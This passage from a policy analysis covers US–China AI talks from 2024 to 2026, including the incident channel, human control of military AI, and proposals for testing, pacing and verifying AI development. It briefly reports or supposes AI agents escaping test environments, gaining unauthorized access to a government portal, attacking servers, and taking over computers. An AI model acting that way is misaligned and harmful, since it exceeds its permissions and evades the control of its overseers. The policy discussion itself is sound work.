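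Treating each country as a single player is another large simplification. Trump, Bessent, Congress and the AI companies want different things, and elections reward short-term success. Threat claims are also used in domestic disputes, such as the one over regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes lawmakers of both American parties talking about AI as a race with China. Even if both governments wanted to pause, each would have to make its own companies comply.

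The games also offer fewer choices than governments have. A government can slow down without stopping, test its models more carefully, or restrict only the most dangerous uses. It can reconsider every few months as the rival's behavior becomes clearer. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this, but a game with a one-time choice does not. A government may also be unable to tell whether the rival has paused.

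Countries can also reduce L without any agreement. A country that repairs the software in its power grid, banks and military systems has less to lose if a rival gets ahead, and the repairs don't threaten other countries. In the worked example, cutting L from 20 to below 12 would make pausing the better choice again, even against a rival that raced.

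## What the two governments have agreed since 2024

Washington and Beijing have made modest agreements on AI since 2024, mostly about talking to each other and keeping people in charge of weapons. They have not agreed to pause or slow AI development. Each government usually publishes its own account of what the leaders agreed, and the accounts do not always match.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official and now at Anthropic, led the American team with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese team. The two sides issued no joint statement. American officials said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese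 officials said they had objected sternly to American restrictions.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to go through the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Carnegie is an American institute, but its account of Chinese motives fits Beijing's own summary of the meeting. Washington refused to ease chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, and no second round took place under Biden.

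Biden and Xi reached a narrow agreement when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included these statements in their written accounts of the meeting.

The promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control was easy for Washington, because the US, Britain and France had already made it. That May, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, so the statement was a bigger step for Beijing. But the leaders did not say what human control requires. An AI system could still judge whether missiles were incoming and recommend a response, and a president could have only a few minutes to accept or reject its advice.

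### Beijing, May 2026

Talks on AI resumed only after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, Guo announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

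The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with a broader agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials use nearly the same phrase but list "respect" before fairness and reciprocity.

The May agreement had no common text, date or agenda. Two months later the governments were still working out who would attend the talks. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American side but that China expected to take another month to decide which ministries to send. In Stanford's DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor nevertheless counted the start of joint institutions among the summit's most profound results. That judgment seemed generous in May, but the two governments later held talks.

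### Washington, September 2026

Trade negotiators handled most of the talks. On September 20, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng's team at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent said the US had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) reported that he also called for more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

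China's commerce ministry describes the September talks as both the first session of the AI dialogue and part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry, which had led in Geneva, was no longer in charge. When a Bloomberg reporter asked in October when the next session would be and who would attend, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible department, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported.

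After Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, each government published a list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from the White House fact sheet and the Chinese State Council's list.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
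| Purpose | exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Incident channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts are the closest they have come to a common text on AI, and they seem to describe the same deal. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry said that countries could discuss the matter further as the technology developed, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*.

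The two versions cover the same incidents only as long as "SI" officially means AI in general. If the US government adopted the researchers' narrower meaning, the American text would no longer cover any incidents involving today's models, but the Chinese text still would.

The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead, with Beijing treating it as a step toward international rules and Washington treating it partly as a substitute for them. Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

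Neither list covers military AI or limits how powerful AI models may become. Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing and managing crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two sides were still working on it in November, slowed by differences within the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

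### How the incident channel is meant to work

Bessent described the channel most fully on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The channel is meant to let either government promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Bessent said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

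If an American company's AI agents got out of a test environment and started attacking servers in China, Chinese officials would see the attack coming from American machines and might conclude that the US government had ordered it. A quick warning would give them another explanation and give the servers' operators time to defend against the attack. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

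For such a warning to do any good, the company has to notice the problem and tell its own government, and officials have to decide that it is serious enough to report. Someone then has to contact the other government, and someone there has to receive the message, believe it and act on it. The public descriptions cover little more than the contact between the governments.

The threshold for sending an alert is undefined. The US proposal in September was about threats to national security. According to Yuyuantantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people involved on the Chinese side of the talks emphasized models that escape or that people can no longer control. They wanted the two governments to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which behavior counts as a serious loss of control.

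These approaches could treat the same incident differently. In June an OpenAI agent got unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. Under the Chinese approach, this might count as a loss of control that Beijing should hear about, even though it did no harm to China. American officials could reasonably say it threatened nobody's national security. Neither approach clearly covers criminals attacking with a model that works as its developer intended, though Bessent has named misuse by non-state groups as a main reason for talking to China.

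Public statements do not name who would staff the line, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Bessent and He, who lead the dialogue, are mainly economic officials. An alert about a runaway model would need someone available at night who can quickly judge a technical report. In the US, that expertise is mostly at the National Security Agency, CAISI and the AI companies.

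The line would also have to stay open when relations are bad. In August 2022 China canceled several military talks with the US after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defense minister had declined a call from the American defense secretary. The AI channel is part of the trade consultations, so a new trade war could interrupt it even if neither side had a complaint about AI.

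The governments have not defined what follows a warning, either. Yuyuantantian wrote that they should settle how quickly to report an incident, what information to share, and what happens if one of them fails to report, but nobody has published answers. Neither government has publicly promised to help if it receives a warning, to keep the warning confidential, or to refrain from exploiting it. The missing promise not to exploit a warning matters most in cybersecurity. If Washington warned Beijing that a model had escaped and was using an unknown flaw in common software, the warning might also help Chinese hackers find the flaw.

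### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, the Straits Times reported. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip. But no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

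The Chinese foreign ministry was more cautious. It said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Beijing had used similar language about human control many times before. The public record does not show whether Beijing agreed to more in private or Bessent turned a general principle into a specific military promise.

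In describing the agreement, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", but later in the same interview said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording could cover a drone's choice of target in the middle of a battle, while the second could let the drone choose its own target as long as a commander had approved the operation. Centrum.cz also asked whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

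Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, supports the principle but thinks it needs clear limits. Liao told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. On this view, unless governments have already decided which choices must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends, leaving a human "involved" but deciding very little.

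In Beijing in May, China announced an agreement before the White House did. In Shenzhen, an American official announced one that Chinese officials did not confirm. A government that announces an agreement alone can describe it to suit itself, and the other can later deny having promised anything.

### The round due in November

The next session of the dialogue was the first test of the September agreement, because the negotiators had put off the details until then. Beijing's account of a November 6 call between He, Bessent and Greer, published by Xinhua, covers trade and China's serious concern about recent American restrictions, but not AI.

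On November 21 the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had confirmed the session for November 27 and were working on the agenda and the list of participants. Three days later the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as a future event in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). No results had become public by early December, and neither government seems to have published an account of the session, so it is unclear whether it took place.

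Other evidence is inconclusive. On December 3 Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, told a conference that the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety and that 2027 should be a "year of implementation". The United Daily News report on the speech does not mention any result from November. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the governments would have another chance to announce something.

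A delay of a few weeks would not mean much by itself. But the channel cannot be relied on in an emergency until the governments agree on what counts as an incident and who takes the call.

### How strong the commitments are

A commitment is stronger if both governments have written it down, if it is clear what would break it, and if each can check whether the other is keeping it. It is also stronger if it requires a government to give something up, because a rival learns very little from a promise to do what that government would have done anyway.

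| Commitment | Written? | Specific? | Verifiable? | Costly to keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Yes, by both | Partly | No | Hardly |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes, by both | Partly, with a month but no agenda | Yes | Hardly |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, by both | No | Only in part | Yes, if used |
| Exchange of testing methods (November 2026) | In Bessent's speech | No | Partly | Somewhat |
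| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | No | No | No | Hardly, as worded |

The dialogue is the easiest to verify, since both governments know whether their officials met. It is also easy to agree to, because a meeting commits nobody to anything. The nuclear promise is much more important, but no one outside a country's command system can tell whether that country is keeping the promise. It is believable mainly because no leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war.

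A specific military commitment, such as requiring a person to approve every strike, would slow down both armed forces and leave each worried that the other was cheating. As Bessent worded it, the commitment adds little that is new. Pentagon policy already requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and Chinese officials have long said that humans must stay in charge of weapons.

The incident channel is the most valuable of the five because it is written and using it could harm a government's own interests. A government that reports a serious accident embarrasses one of its own companies, reveals something about what its models can do, and gives its rival material for the next threat narrative. Governments would therefore be most tempted to stay silent about the worst accidents. Officials can test the line by sending a message, but a lack of reports could mean either that nothing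 has happened or that the other side is hiding an accident.

Exchanging testing methods raises a milder version of the same problem. American and Chinese testers could learn from each other how to find dangerous behavior before a model goes on sale. But a detailed test for hacking ability also shows what the testers know about hacking, so each side has a reason to share only its less useful methods.

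### Why talks began while the accusations continued

The two governments did not soften their claims about each other before they started talking. Bessent gave his "no day after tomorrow" speech on September 8 and met He Lifeng twelve days later. Guo's rebuke about threat narratives came less than a week before the New York session.

The accusations continued after the September agreement. On November 16 the US tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing criticized a new American pact with nine countries on AI supply chains. According to China News Service (2026), Mao Ning said countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive groups in AI, but added that the two sides were staying in touch about the leaders' meeting. Three days later Trump and Xi met. When Bessent announced their agreement on military AI in an interview, he also said the US had to keep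 its lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On December 4 Guo accused countries that abuse export controls of building a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

This record is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Beijing's complaint, that threat narratives stop governments from cooperating, because Washington and Beijing still met. The narratives may have limited what the two governments were willing to promise, and the commitments so far mostly require little of either. But the record cannot show what the two sides would have agreed in a friendlier atmosphere.

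Cyberattacks gave both governments a reason to talk even without trusting each other. Criminals could use a model like Mythos against banks or power grids in either country. Xi told Trump in September that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and Bessent has raised nearly the same concern about non-state groups. Anews reported that Beijing has since proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, which suggests that its concern is not merely diplomatic. The controls would also help China in its rivalry with the US by keeping useful tools out of foreign hands.

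According to Infostart, Reuters reported that the negotiators at the AI talks in New York also did not discuss American limits on advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. This avoided the disagreement that had contributed to the failure of the Geneva talks, where each side had come to discuss a different subject. Before the September talks, the Carnegie Endowment argued that Washington should again reject any trade of chips for safety promises.

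The separation is fragile, though. The same two officials lead both the AI dialogue and the trade consultations, and Beijing objected to American restrictions in their call on November 6. If China concluded that the safety talks were producing nothing it wanted, it could easily bring chips back into them. Keeping the subjects apart also suits Washington more than Beijing, because the US can then discuss shared dangers without giving up any of its advantage in compute.

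Bessent has offered another explanation, that China entered the talks because the US is ahead. In July, Chinese commentators said instead that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China signed up 28 other countries to its new AI organization (Asia Times, 2026).

The timing does not fit Bessent's account very well. The US was also ahead in May 2024, when the Geneva talks failed, so a large lead does not by itself produce agreement. The British government's tests of open-weight models suggest that China has been catching up in cyber skills since 2025. A smaller lead may even have helped, because Washington would have more to gain from a warning line if a Chinese model could attack American systems.

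Improved relations also explain part of the timing of the AI talks. By the Beijing summit, the two governments had spent six months backing away from the trade war of 2025 and had eased some controls on chips and rare earths. In September they agreed to keep working toward tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and extended their trade truce by two months. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and each meeting gave officials a deadline to produce something to announce. These deadlines may have done as much as any fear of AI to bring about the talks.

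## Proposals for deeper commitments and how they could be checked

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other of accidents. Many people want them to go further, with proposals ranging from exchanging accident reports to jointly halting the development of frontier AI. The proposals that would reduce the danger most also tend to require each country to give up the most, and they are the hardest to check.

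Amodei arranged his own proposals in steps. In September he asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, asked companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits, and asked democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". According to HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車*, he divided coordination with China into four levels:

1. a ban on plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons
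2. common tests, before a model's release, for cyber risk, biological risk and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend)
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps to build better AI
4. a worldwide slowdown or pause, which Amodei thought unlikely any time soon

The pause goes beyond the rest of his plan. He wrote in the same essay that pacing did not mean halting model training, and in November Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He did not make the exchange of accident reports a separate level, although it would be easier to agree on than any of the four levels.

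### Accident reports

The incident channel is for warnings during an emergency, while a report written afterward explains what went wrong so that other developers can avoid the same fault. Airlines exchange such reports even though they compete for passengers.

The Hugging Face attack shows how such exchanges could help. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, investigated the attack and published its findings, which both Chinese and American developers can read. Xiao writes that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent. For broader exchanges, Xiao suggests that each country name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and that a joint technical group meet regularly. Expert knowledge of frontier AI is concentrated in companies and universities, and the officials who would manage a crisis mostly lack it.

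Washington would give up little by sharing what American companies already publish, while Beijing would give up more because Chinese companies disclose less. Each government could check some of the other's reports. An attack on outside computers leaves traces that the victims can find, so hiding it is risky. But a failed escape attempt by a model leaves evidence only inside the company, so a government could omit it from its reports with little fear of exposure.

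### Common tests

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compares testing AI models to crash-testing cars and says he wants the two governments to discuss how to run a "red team", a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. He thinks such talks are more realistic than in 2024 because Chinese researchers have started red-teaming. Shanghai AI Laboratory built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled Anthropic's. But as of 2025, by Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

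Each country would have to reveal something about how it tests, and its companies might have to delay releasing models. Singer would keep secret the prompts that testers use to get sensitive data out of a model, as well as specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could itself be dangerous.

In the 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They concluded that shared protocols and research on verification were suitable for cooperation. A protocol might require testers to try to hijack an AI agent before its release, but leave out the attacks that worked best. Verification research is useful to both countries because each wants to catch the other cheating.

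Checking test results is easier for Washington than for Beijing. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and repeat the tests, as the US government did with DeepSeek's. Chinese testers cannot do the same with a closed American model, and Semafor noted that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese research institute access to Mythos. Chinese experts are therefore likely to insist on reciprocity. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would welcome exchanges on test methods and accident reports, but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A trusted laboratory in a third country could test both countries' models, though neither government has proposed this.

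### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Amodei hoped that Trump and Xi would agree in September to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to the blog post *Silly* (2026), which attacks the idea. The leaders announced no such ban. A ban would seem to require little of either country, since both belong to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which already prohibits the weapons themselves.

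The convention also shows the danger of a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. *Silly* asks how anyone would detect a violation of an AI ban before a country used the resulting weapon, and there is no good answer for secret military work.

A ban would work better against private groups. The two governments could require developers to ensure their models refuse to help with pathogens, and each could check by sending forbidden requests to the other's public models. But users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the rule would have little effect unless developers also kept dangerous knowledge out of the models or withheld the weights of the most capable ones. That would be a sacrifice for China, whose companies lead in open-weight models, and would also affect American companies that publish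 weights.

Limits on cyberattacks are harder because both governments' intelligence agencies carry them out. Xiao proposes that the countries list types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled attacks. Power grids and hospitals would be obvious candidates for protection. Each country would give up a possible weapon against the other in wartime, and could check compliance only by finding intruders in its own networks and working out who sent them. That can take years, as it did with Volt Typhoon.

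In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. Security companies saw less Chinese hacking of that kind for a while, but in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the agreement. A promise about AI attacks might similarly restrain both sides while relations were good.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to build on the 2024 US–China statement on nuclear weapons by having other nuclear powers join it. Russia would be the important addition, since Britain and France have already made the same promise. Sun also wants Washington and Beijing to agree on specific "red lines" for AI in nuclear command, since a total ban there is unrealistic. A red line could, for example, forbid AI systems from sending launch orders. Neither country could confirm that the other was complying without seeing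 its command system, which no nuclear power would allow.

### What inspectors could see

More ambitious limits would require each country to find out what is happening inside the other's data centers. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) divides the methods into those a country can use alone, such as satellite photography, and those that need the rival's consent, such as inspections.

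| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much training a country could do | Smuggled or undeclared chips, and how owners use the rest |
| Satellite images | Large data centers, from their size, power lines and cooling | Small sites and what the computers are doing |
| Visits to data centers | The number and type of chips and how they are connected | What happens between visits |
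| Records kept by chips | Whether the declared work matches the work done | Chips without the system, or with a falsified one |
| Evaluators inside companies | Training plans, safety tests and the internal use of models | Secret projects elsewhere |

Counting chips is the most practical place to start because only a few companies make advanced ones. How accurate the count must be depends on the limit. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

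An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 35 percent of that, one chip completes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 33,000 chip-days. Sixteen chips would need almost six years, which explains why the draft treats clusters of that size as harmless. But ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. If a count missed 1 percent of them, the missing 28,000 could together reach the limit in little more than a day.

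A higher limit would be easier to enforce. The same 28,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to carry out 10²⁷ operations, which is nearer the scale of the largest recent training runs. Inspectors could therefore detect a secret attempt to match the most advanced models through scale alone long before they could enforce a strict ban.

Satellites can help detect the largest data centers, since 100,000 H100s and their cooling use more electricity than 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can't show whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a log of its training, and an inspector would rerun a sample of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. No country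 uses such a system on a large scale. Beijing suspected back doors in Nvidia's H20 and would be unlikely to trust monitoring features that American companies had built into their chips.

Embedded evaluators can learn the most. HK01 reports that Anthropic's evaluators will have desks, badges and company laptops, and can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editing. The company can remove material for reasons such as national security or trade secrets, but not because it is embarrassing. In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha objects that Anthropic invites its own evaluators, whereas bank examiners work for the government. Sinha also cites David Sacks' point that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Evaluators employed by a public agency would be more independent, but an American agency's staff would not reassure Beijing, and no American company would give Chinese officials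 free access to its offices.

### What arms control could count

In The New Indian Express, Sinha contrasts Amodei's plan with the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from an atmospheric explosion thousands of miles away, so each side could detect the other's violations without its permission. Underground tests could look like earthquakes on instruments, and settling doubtful cases required on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven inspections a year, and Moscow would accept no more than three. The negotiators banned only the tests they could detect, and both countries kept improving their weapons by testing underground.

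The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were also limited to what each side could see. In 1972 they produced a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could photograph silos and the yards where submarines were built, and each side promised not to hide its launchers or interfere with the other's satellites. The freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, which satellites could not see, and both countries later added more warheads.

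Amodei offers SALT as a model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement. The comparison works better for data centers, which are visible, and for chips, which a few factories produce. To measure the rate of self-improvement, inspectors would need to know how capable a laboratory's best private model was on two dates and how much of the gain came from research done by AI. They would also need an agreed scale of capability, which does not exist.

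Better training methods are especially hard to police because they take up no space. Epoch AI has estimated that they cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. At that rate, a fixed limit on training compute would, after two years, allow a model that would have needed about nine times as much compute at the start. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", as Sinha noted. Sinha calls the missing instrument a "speedometer nobody has built".

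### A speed limit on AI research

In November Amodei proposed a rule that a company would have to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one. This rule avoids the need to measure a rate. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

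Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly short. He optimistically guesses that AI would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous level once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. These totals may overstate the delay, because people and older models would continue the research during each wait.

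Under such a rule, each country would lose some of the speed that AI adds to its research. The US would probably lose more at first, because its companies are ahead and have more compute for automated experiments. A 90-day wait is about as long as the lead that Raschka measured in December, so the US could lose that lead if China did not adopt the same rule.

Evaluators embedded in a company could check compliance fairly easily if they had the date training ended and the logs showing which model the company's researchers were using. Outsiders could not, since a laboratory can use a model internally for months without telling anyone it exists. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead suggests spacing out frontier models on the calendar, because the public can see the dates. That works for releases, but a laboratory could keep its new models private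 and use them to build better ones.

Another of Amodei's proposals, a system of checkpoints, may suit an agreement better. A company whose model reached a certain ability could continue only after meeting the matching safety standard. For example, a model that could break out of most sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test AI, would have to show almost no tendency to escape and take over other computers. Inspectors would have to judge a particular model's behavior rather than the speed of a whole laboratory. Amodei proposed this for companies in democracies, and extending it to China would require common tests, which the two governments have yet to develop.

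Amodei himself expects a speed limit with China to be "very difficult" because of military incentives to move forward. He warns that if democracies held back and China later stopped complying, Chinese AI could become strong enough to dominate other countries, according to UDN's *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」 環球時報指是冷戰劇本*.

### A mutual slowdown or pause

Scher and colleagues want the US and China to lead a coalition that would halt dangerous advances while people kept using today's AI. The agreement would cap the size of training runs and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. They think it could work technically but admit the political will is missing. The ban on research would be the hardest part to enforce, because scientists can develop ideas with little equipment.

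In June Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company considered a pause by one company easier to arrange but mostly useless, since it would give the lead to whoever kept going.

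Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety work needs. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. Lifland proposes that the US first pause its AI research and development, to show Beijing it is serious, and then negotiate. If Beijing insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

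A US pause would be a strong signal because it would require a substantial sacrifice. But a lead of a few months leaves little time for talks, and the SALT freeze took more than two years to negotiate. Washington might have to end the pause before the talks produced anything, which would give Beijing a reason to stall.

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security firm Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a treaty is unlikely. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to order a stop only after an AI accident with a large death toll, and say the technology to verify that China had stopped does not yet exist.

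The Senate is a smaller obstacle than the brothers suggest. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators, but Congress approved the 1972 missile freeze by joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each house. The lack of verification technology is a better reason for doubt, because a frightened president could order a pause in a day but could not build an inspection system that quickly.

### Does a lead help in bargaining?

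According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic expects productive talks when the US has a large lead, and Amodei wants to widen the lead over the next three to five years to make room for negotiation. But in September he feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the two countries need an agreement on loss of control long before the US has built the lead that is supposed to make one possible.

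Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, also believes that Washington is in a strong position, as the title of Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* suggests. But his own account shows how this might look to China. When he told a counterpart in Beijing that American and Soviet leaders had spent more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis building toward nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

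In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that Beijing will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling, meaning measures that would choke China's progress in AI, to win a deal that binds both countries. They call this exchange "trade throttling for pacing".

The two plans use American strength differently. Amodei wants coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls", so China would remain behind after signing. Under a trade of throttling for pacing, Beijing would gain by agreeing, because Washington would hold back measures it could otherwise take. The US gains no leverage from threatening measures it would take whatever China did.

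The history of nuclear arms control supports Goldstein and Salib's view. In 2020 the Trump administration asked China to join nuclear talks with Russia, and Beijing refused, saying its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. Moscow did not have to accept an inferior position in the 1972 freeze. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 launchers for land-based missiles and the US about 1,050, while the US stayed ahead in warheads and bombers, so each government could tell its generals that it had kept an advantage.

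A bargain over throttling soon raises the question of chips, which Singer would keep out of any deal. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the wider competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Caution about chips makes practical sense because Washington could not take back delivered chips if Beijing broke its promises. Rented compute would be easier to trade, since an American company could cut off a Chinese customer within hours and would have some record of what the customer had done. But Beijing might refuse to depend on a supplier that could cut it off so easily.

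Some doubt that any deal is worth the risk. Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. Senators James Lankford, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, were open to talks, though Kim wanted more details. *Silly* argues that depending on Beijing to honor a weapons ban would be "national suicide". That objection would be fair if an agreement rested on trust alone, but the Center for American Progress argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest instead. The US and the Soviet Union did not trust each other in 1963, but they could sign the test ban because each could detect the other's atmospheric tests.

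Chinese scholars have their own conditions. Besides reciprocity, Cai wants talks to be limited to serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command, and not used as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. Cai also wants developing countries to have a say, while researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argue that only the US and China can lead the way to effective global rules. The two views are compatible if the two countries settle the technical details first and then open their arrangements to others, though countries that joined later might have little left to decide. None of these Chinese proposals would slow the development of AI.

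### Which steps are within reach

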